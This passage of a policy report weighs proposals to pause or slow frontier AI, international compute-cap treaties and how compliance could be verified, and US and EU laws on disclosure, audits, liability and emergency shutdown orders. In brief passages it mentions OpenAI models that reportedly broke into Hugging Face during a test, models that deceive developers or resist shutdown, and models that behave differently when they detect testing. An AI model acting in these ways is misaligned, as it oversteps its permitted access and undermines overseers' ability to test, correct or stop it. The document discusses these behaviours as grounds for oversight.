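Many people inside the industry favour a slower pace without endorsing a ban. In July 2026 more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned of a real risk that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". NDTV quotes these words from Sanders, and they appear to come from the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments.

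Slowing development could give outside testers time to examine each model. If they need three months per model and a company produces a stronger one every two months, they fall further behind with each release. A new model every four months would let them finish. This approach would not require proof that alignment is solved, and it would delay most of AI's benefits only a little. But it helps only if safety work does not slow down equally. It also does little to address the concern that the next few models will be fatal, because developers would still build them.

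Slowing down also depends on the companies acting together. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Hassabis and Amodei say they would slow down if others did the same. Such statements commit a company to little while that condition is unmet. They would be more credible if the companies supported a law requiring all of them to slow down.

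In early December 2026, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. Writing good laws is a more modest aim than solving alignment, and legislators could plausibly achieve it within a few years.

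Irreplaceable modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, which answered the charge of unilateral disarmament. A halt that Congress imposed on American companies would face that charge unless China accepted something similar.

### Public opinion on the pace of AI

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". People who want better testing, people worried about their jobs and people who want all frontier work to stop could all give that answer. The poll is good evidence that a slowdown would be popular, but it doesn't show that most Americans support a halt. A question about a halt would have to mention its drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or a smaller lead over China, and support might be lower.

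Votes provide a little evidence of how much people care. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from November in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, and many people object to data centres because of electricity prices and water use. Someone with those concerns might accept a data centre that pays for its own power, even if a company is using it to train a dangerous model.

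### Stored-up progress

A halt on training may not stop the advances that make training more effective. Chips would keep improving, researchers could find better algorithms, and companies might go on buying hardware. When the halt ended, developers could use all of this at once. Critics call the stored-up computing power a hardware overhang. A sudden jump in capability could be more dangerous than steady progress, because nobody would have experience with the systems in between.

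Sastry and colleagues give a doubling time of six months for training compute and about two and a quarter years for the computation that a dollar buys. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result each year. Without a halt, effective compute would then double three times a year. The table applies these rates to a five-year halt to give a rough estimate.

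| What continues during the halt | Gain available when it ends | Former progress this equals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve, budgets stay fixed | About 5 times | 9 months |
| Chips and algorithms improve, budgets stay fixed | About 150 times | 2 years and 5 months |
| Chips and algorithms improve, and companies keep expanding their clusters | About 33,000 times | 5 years |

In the last case, the halt causes no lasting delay, and five years of progress could arrive in one training run. In the middle case, developers would still be about two and a half years behind where they would have been without the halt, but they would face a large jump. Better chips alone cause a much smaller problem. The objection is therefore very strong against a halt that only forbids large training runs.

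A wider halt could limit the number of advanced chips as well as their use. Governments could also raise the permitted training compute in steps after the halt, so that stored hardware came into use gradually. If the first new models were held to the old compute level, only the improvement in algorithms would arrive at once, a factor of 32 or about 20 months of progress at the former rate. Restricting algorithms is much harder and would require a government to limit research and publication. That would seriously reduce scientific freedom, which supporters of a long halt should take into account. A jump would also be less frightening if researchers had used the five years to learn how to control the next models.

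### Lost benefits and work that moves abroad

People would go without some benefits during a halt, and a few of the losses would be permanent. A patient who dies in the third year cannot benefit from a cure that AI helps to find in the tenth. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the disadvantages of their plan. The loss is smaller than critics sometimes suggest, because a halt on new frontier models would not have to withdraw existing ones, which hospitals and companies are still learning to use. Casar likewise says that his bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes that the AI still allowed will lead to medical breakthroughs.

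If only one country halts, companies have a reason to train models abroad and researchers have a reason to follow them. The United States can punish its own companies for this, and the Sanders bill would use export controls to keep chips from foreign projects. Neither measure would stop Chinese developers who have their own chips, so the length of a unilateral halt matters a great deal. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A new AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists and write rules on a subject with few settled standards. This work could easily take longer than the American lead of about seven months. Casar acknowledges that some critics reject a mandatory national pause without an international agreement, and his bill would require the new department to pursue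 one. But the pause would begin before any agreement existed, so those critics have a good point about the sequence.

### Whether a halt could end

Barnett and Scher say they do not yet know all the technical problems that researchers must solve before development can safely resume. They describe a halt as an incomplete strategy and leave later questions largely open, including whether a single international laboratory should then do the work. Their caution is honest, but it makes it hard to believe that the halt would end. Officials who restarted development would take the blame for a disaster, while few people would blame them for waiting another year. Agencies might also come to depend on the restriction, as might companies that it protects from new competitors.

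A halt could also end too early, because investors would want returns and each government would suspect the others of cheating. A fixed 20-year halt, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, would give everyone a date to plan around, but that date wouldn't depend on what researchers had learned by then.

Governments could reduce both dangers by setting tests in advance. For example, a developer might have to show that independent examiners can detect a hidden goal planted in a model, first in small systems and then in larger ones. Each success would permit a limited increase in training compute, and a failure would stop the next increase. The tests would give researchers a definite goal, though passing them would not prove that a far more capable system was safe. Governments would also need to agree in advance which events would make them use an Off Switch, or they would have to argue about that during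 the emergency.

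## What would an international treaty do, and could compliance be checked?

A treaty could restrain developers in every country that joined it, but few governments would comply unless they could check on their rivals. The main proposals would ban training runs above a set size, allow them under supervision, or reserve them for a joint project.

### Prohibiting large training runs

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would ban all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including military ones, and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Developers of the regulated systems would have to follow rules such as those on information security and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they used.

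These limits are very low. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. Regulation would therefore start below GPT-2's level, and GPT-4 would be 20 times over the cap. Miotti's ban also covers possession and use, so companies would apparently have to withdraw GPT-4 and every larger model.

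The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets the same ceiling for new models but leaves existing ones in use. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025, and nobody could train these further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do, and they call their numbers best guesses.

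### Allowing development under supervision

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train very large models as long as they passed audits. The threshold would be set by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries. An institute would examine each model's inner workings at intervals during training, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. Military projects and international laboratories would not be exempt.

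This treaty depends on tests that are still unreliable. Britain's institute says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

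The treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. If institutes had to prove danger, most models would go ahead. Scholefield and colleagues instead want models to go ahead only if the institutes are convinced that the risk is acceptable. Probably no frontier developer could offer strong proof of that today, so a strict institute could turn the conditional treaty into a ban.

Belfield proposes linking two new institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their domestic rules. This would put strong pressure on countries that import all their chips, but much less on the two countries that matter most, the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and China, which is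 developing its own.

### Building it together

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose allowing only one organisation in the world to train models above roughly 10^24 FLOP. The organisation would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce their abilities in designs that people can understand. It would move on to stronger models only after proving the existing ones safe. Its early products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and all member states would share them.

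The consortium would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory could slow safety research by shutting out competing approaches, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also warn that the consortium's discoveries could be dangerous if they leaked, since a method that makes a small model more capable might also work on a large one. They do not address whether states would agree to the plan.

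Belfield's version of joint development is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. One reason to pool resources is cost. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so China would spend years watching a rival bloc build the most powerful AI, and might react much as it would to an American national project.

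| Proposal | No supervision | Supervision | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Below 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | Below 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Above 10^24, with a few exceptions |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Below a threshold still to be set | Above it | Runs that fail an audit |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Below about 10^26, rising over time | Above it | Runs that regulators refuse |
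| Hausenloy and colleagues | Below a lower threshold, not specified | Between the two thresholds | Above 10^24, except in the consortium |

### One training run, step by step

Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

1. Before training starts, France reports the plan to the Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement. The report includes the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute.
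2. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must consent in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
3. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.
4. The technical body can also ask for the finished model.

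If the company had wanted to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, its request would normally be refused. The technical body could make an exception for something like medical technology, but the United States or China could veto it. If the company trained the model in secret, France would have to stop the run and report it. If France refused, other members could try diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

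This procedure gives the US and Chinese governments a veto over every sizeable training run in every member country, including each other's. That would reassure both governments, but other countries have less reason to like it. An inspector could delay a foreign company's model to help a competitor at home. Inspectors would also see the company's code and data, and although they couldn't take away any storage devices, they could remember useful ideas. The approved list reduces this problem somewhat, because code made up of approved techniques should contain few secrets.

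Under the conditional treaty, a French institute would audit the model and the French government would order any pause. France would give up much less control, but its rivals would have to trust a French institute's judgement of a French company. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspections to reduce the rivals' suspicion.

### Finding the chips

Verification starts with locating the chips. The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Countries would register the location, type and number of these chips, update the register every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

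Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, which limits what anyone could do with one small cluster.

New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen able to make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could also check where a chip is by having a server at a known place send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

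Chips sold before the register existed are a bigger problem. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10^24 ceiling in about a month. They would draw only about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, so they would be much harder to spot than a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. They would use intelligence agencies, purchase records and informants to look for hidden chips, since a government that wanted to cheat would not declare them.

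### Checking what the chips are doing

Power meters and infrared images can show that a large computing cluster is running, but they can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. Ansari found no published estimate of how often these methods would raise false alarms.

Software can detect AI training better by analysing how a cluster uses its processors, memory and network. In one set of experiments, it did so with 95 percent accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software classified both kinds of job with 95 percent accuracy, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could reasonably check 60 jobs, so the software would be a useful filter. However, nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their training.

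A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, someone could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 runs of 10^22 each. Banks compare records to catch customers who divide a large payment into small ones, and compute providers would have to do the same to catch split training runs. New methods also let distant computers train a model together over ordinary internet connections, and start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion weights. These models are still much smaller than frontier models, but they weaken the assumption that all serious training takes place in a few large buildings.

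On-site inspectors can deal with many of these problems without new technology. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch everything continuously.

### Meters, seals and replays

Meters on the chips would reduce the need for inspectors. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. One stronger design puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. Another spreads 10,000 tiny off-switches across the chip, which shut it down unless they receive fresh licences. At about 40,000 transistors each, the switches would use only 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Nobody has shown a working prototype of either design.

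Developers might also prove what they trained without opening the whole process to inspectors. They would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A checker would then rerun a few stretches of training to see whether each one produces the next saved copy. To keep the model secret, they could do this on a computer both sides trust. Researchers have not yet shown that the method is secure against forgery or practical for frontier models.

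| Readiness, according to Ansari | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Secure on-chip meters, proof of training, off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training that cannot start until several governments sign electronically |

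Ansari concludes that, except for inspection, the tools a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. He cites estimates that on-chip tools would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started in 2027, the tools would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035. By then, he thinks, chip production may have spread to so many countries that nobody could require every manufacturer to include them. These maturity ratings are one author's reading of published research, and secret work may be further ahead.

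Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, rather than hardware that is impossible to defeat. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the traces. He is more worried about a government planting a weakness during manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

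Scher and colleagues think existing tools could support an agreement if governments gather the chips in declared facilities and admit inspectors. Their approach relies on intrusive inspection to make up for missing technology. This would probably work for large data centres, but the case is weaker for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

### Watching the researchers

Better algorithms leave no heat signature, so under the MIRI draft governments would detect forbidden research by interviewing researchers, collecting intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Miotti's treaty also protects whistleblowers and adds a hotline between national leaders.

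Informants would be most useful when a company hides a project from its own government. If the government is running the project, a researcher who reports it may face prison whatever the treaty promises. Another state could offer protection abroad, but few people would want to rely on it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking thousands of scientists would also give governments a tool they could abuse, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

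### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only about 10^22 a little over four years from now. The MIRI draft would then let a developer train such a model without telling anyone, unless its thresholds had changed.

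Governments could lower the thresholds at the same rate. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, and the drift over a year would be threefold. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest revising the thresholds every couple of months, which would limit the drift between revisions to about 20 percent. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must agree to the change.

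Lowering the thresholds would eventually affect ordinary users, however. If the limit on unmonitored clusters also fell to a third each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and would later cover home computers. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

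They would therefore ban both large training runs and research that advances general AI. The research ban would restrict scientific freedom, and it is the part of the agreement that other states would find hardest to verify. A treaty without it could still delay advanced AI by several years, which would be more useful to governments that want time to prepare than to those that want a halt lasting decades.

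### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, sets safety standards and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Like nuclear material, advanced chips have civilian and military uses, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

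Critics reply that AI is software, which nobody can physically lock away. Belfield answers that a finished model is software but training one takes huge, visible facilities, so inspectors should concentrate on training. This is a good answer for frontier models before release, but it does little about weights that someone has stolen or published. Chips, unlike uranium, also emit no radiation that could help inspectors detect smuggling.

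A second objection is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in the 1950s and do not agree about AI. Belfield expects tests of new models to supply the evidence, and he points out that the IAEA also began modestly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and inspections became more thorough over decades. But if AI developers are only a few years from dangerous systems, an agency that grows that slowly will be too late.

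The nuclear comparison fits some treaties better than others. Countries accept nuclear inspections partly because they get help with nuclear energy in return, and Belfield's proposed agency would make a similar offer. Countries would get much less under the MIRI draft, mainly monitored chips for running existing AI and permitted applications.

A prohibition would also need a better record than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, which still counts as a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard four failures would be disastrous. For someone more worried about criminals misusing AI, a treaty that stopped most proliferation would be well worth having.

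### One institution or several

Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubt that governments will create a single AI agency soon. Scholefield and colleagues report that the pair cite rivalry between states, different approaches in the United States, China and the European Union, and the time it takes to ratify treaties. Klein and Patrick instead expect a "regime complex", in which many overlapping institutions handle parts of the problem and countries join different ones. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, United Nations agencies and smaller clubs of states.

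This forecast already looks right. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, a joint committee of two international standards bodies writes technical standards, and several governments have formed a network of safety institutes. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China had no single official institute in early 2025, but researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

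Overlapping institutions are a less convincing way to control the most dangerous systems. They can share test results and agree on terms, but a government that wants to cheat can stay out of any that would inspect it. Villalobos and Maas, also cited in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest a framework convention as a compromise. States would first sign a general treaty and then negotiate detailed protocols on a published timetable, as they did under the United Nations climate convention. This lets governments begin before they agree on numerical limits, though they may never agree on them.

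### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump rejected "globalist regulation". The agreement is compatible with that statement because an incident channel involves no limits on training runs and no inspectors. An agreement that let Chinese officials veto an American company's next model would be very hard to reconcile with it.

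The incident channel still has some value for a future treaty. It resembles the hotline in Miotti's draft, and Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building before adding limits. A channel can show whether each side reports its accidents honestly, but not whether either side would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

Taiwan would complicate any further step, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and probably could not sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A chip agreement could use a similar arrangement if Beijing accepted it.

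## What can binding national rules demand of developers?

A national legislature can regulate developers within its territory without a rival country's consent. It can require as little as a published safety document or as much as approval before training a model. Incident reports, audits, liability and emergency orders fall between these. Stricter requirements can prevent more harm, but most of them depend on officials measuring things that nobody yet measures well.

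### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it, according to JD Supra. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

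New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts similar duties on companies of the same size. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

Disclosure works only if someone can tell whether a published statement is true. California also lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can comply fully. Even so, employees and courts can hold a company to a promise it has published.

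The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would bring much of this into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe it happened. A developer that monitors its models badly may never learn enough for the deadline to start. The bill partly makes up for this by also letting members of the public file reports.

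Officials also need a clear definition of an incident. The bill covers stolen weights, loss of control and models deceiving their developers, but it doesn't define loss of control. It also excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test with a different purpose, so the exclusion probably wouldn't cover them, though a company's lawyers might argue otherwise.

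Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report a model that resists shutdown or can speed up the development of stronger AI, even if the model has harmed nobody, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-weight models are mostly exempt from the first two duties.

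The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Developers of all models in this category must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Models with open weights are not exempt at this level.

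Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

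GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below California's, which is ten times higher. The Commission can estimate operations more easily than it can judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough. To make that judgment, its staff would have to evaluate a model nearly as well as the people who built it.

### Checking the developer's work

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. This verifier would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to fixing technical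 standards in law, because the methods can change as the models do.

Under the bill's test of adequacy, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance were 9 percent. A rule that capped the chance of disaster at one in a thousand would reject it. Since nobody can measure a 2 percent chance of something that has never happened, verifiers would in practice mostly judge a company's procedures.

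The developer doesn't have to follow the verifier's recommendations. It has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on it. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refused access and for missing or misleading reports, but no penalty for rejecting a recommendation.

The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad securities. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier must lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which will make them easier to recruit and may make them less careful.

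There may not be enough verifiers or officials. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, so a shortage of qualified organisations could delay this duty indefinitely. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but the bill provides no budget for this, only a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill's thin provision for staff.

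### Liability

Liability needs fewer officials, because the people harmed bring the cases. A court still has to establish which model acted, who was running it and whether it caused the damage, so liability works badly unless companies keep good logs.

Existing law is also hard to apply when a model does something that would be illegal for a person, since the model can't be sued and its developer may not have intended it. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make the developer liable in such cases, according to the National Law Review. Under such a law, Hugging Face could presumably sue over a break-in without proving that anyone at OpenAI ordered it. Crowell & Moring describe a similar bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which covers hacking by AI agents. Both proposals would suit damage that a company can afford to pay for but would do little about a disaster that bankrupts it.

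### An emergency order from start to finish

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order. If a verifier concludes that a new model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for example because it could help users attack power grids, the verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

On 5 March the secretary serves a provisional order that suspends the model, including its use inside the company. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. The secretary can skip this step if there is no time, but must explain why in writing. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days.

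On 10 March the developer asks for a hearing. The secretary has until 9 April to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the secretary decides on the last day, the provisional order lapses on 16 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order requires a written finding that the risk is real and imminent.

The secretary issues the order on 14 April. It lasts 90 days, until 13 July, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can now go to the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before 14 April, courts could consider only a constitutional claim, so the model would have been suspended for 40 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

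The secretary must lift the order if the developer fixes the fault. A developer that defies the order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defies it could spend ten years in prison. The order would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, because it covers only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

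For this to work, the government has to recognise an imminent risk, and the bill gives little guidance on how to do that. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A cautious secretary might therefore suspend many frontier models, while one friendly to the industry might never suspend any.

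Much would depend on who held the office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chips. A power to suspend a company's main product would attract similar suspicions, justified or not.

### Other routes to a shutdown

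Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a court order would better protect developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary decisions by officials. It would also be slower, though courts can issue urgent orders within hours when the evidence is ready.

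The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Moran, would require developers to maintain shutdown mechanisms that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The regulator would need to know how many copies of a model are running, where they are and how long a shutdown takes. Regular drills could measure all of this, so this duty is easier to enforce than most of the others, at least while the model stays on known servers.

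The two House bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act makes an order from the commerce secretary the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A later law could create another route only by expressly referring to that section of the act. Congress would have to choose between the departments or add language linking the bills. The exclusivity clause could also limit export controls, which the Commerce Department has already used to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their cyber abilities.

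### Licences and charters

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to obtain a licence. Large developers would have to register each year, but only by filing a form and paying a fee. The framework of Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closer to licensing, with enforceable standards and independent audits before release. If a failed audit blocked release, the audit requirement would in effect be a licensing requirement. Other Democrats favour a federal charter like a bank's, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require both a charter and approval of each model.

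Drug regulation is the best example of licensing that protected the public. In 1960 an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide, relatively few of them American. Trials can show fairly reliably what a drug does to patients, but tests of frontier models are much less reliable, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

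A licence is also only as reliable as the people who examine the product. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency that lacked specialists would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

Other licences have mainly protected those who held them. New York City capped the number of taxi medallions, and by 2014 one could sell for about $1 million. When ride-hailing companies avoided the cap, the price collapsed. New American bank charters fell from more than 100 a year before the financial crisis to almost none in the years afterwards, though low interest rates and weak demand probably explain much of that.

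The taxi case is a poor guide to AI because nobody proposes a fixed number of licences. The cost of compliance matters more. If it were $50 million, it would add 5 percent to the budget of a developer spending $1 billion but ruin one spending $20 million. Exempting small developers avoids most of this problem. Conditions that suit one kind of business are harder to deal with. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw any model would end the release of open weights at the frontier and leave the market to companies that sell access.

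President Trump has argued that AI executives' calls for regulation make no sense. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when an industry's leaders ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics of licensing would answer that established companies often ask for rules they can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Neither view proves much about a particular bill, because an executive can fear the technology and also see a commercial advantage in regulating it.

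Licensing individual models is premature while tests are this weak. The case for a charter is stronger because officials could examine things they can already judge, such as security, staff, monitoring and shutdown drills, and keep examining them between releases.

### Models, uses or companies

Most of these laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company.

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test | Highest civil penalty |
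|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year | $3 million per repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
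| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same |
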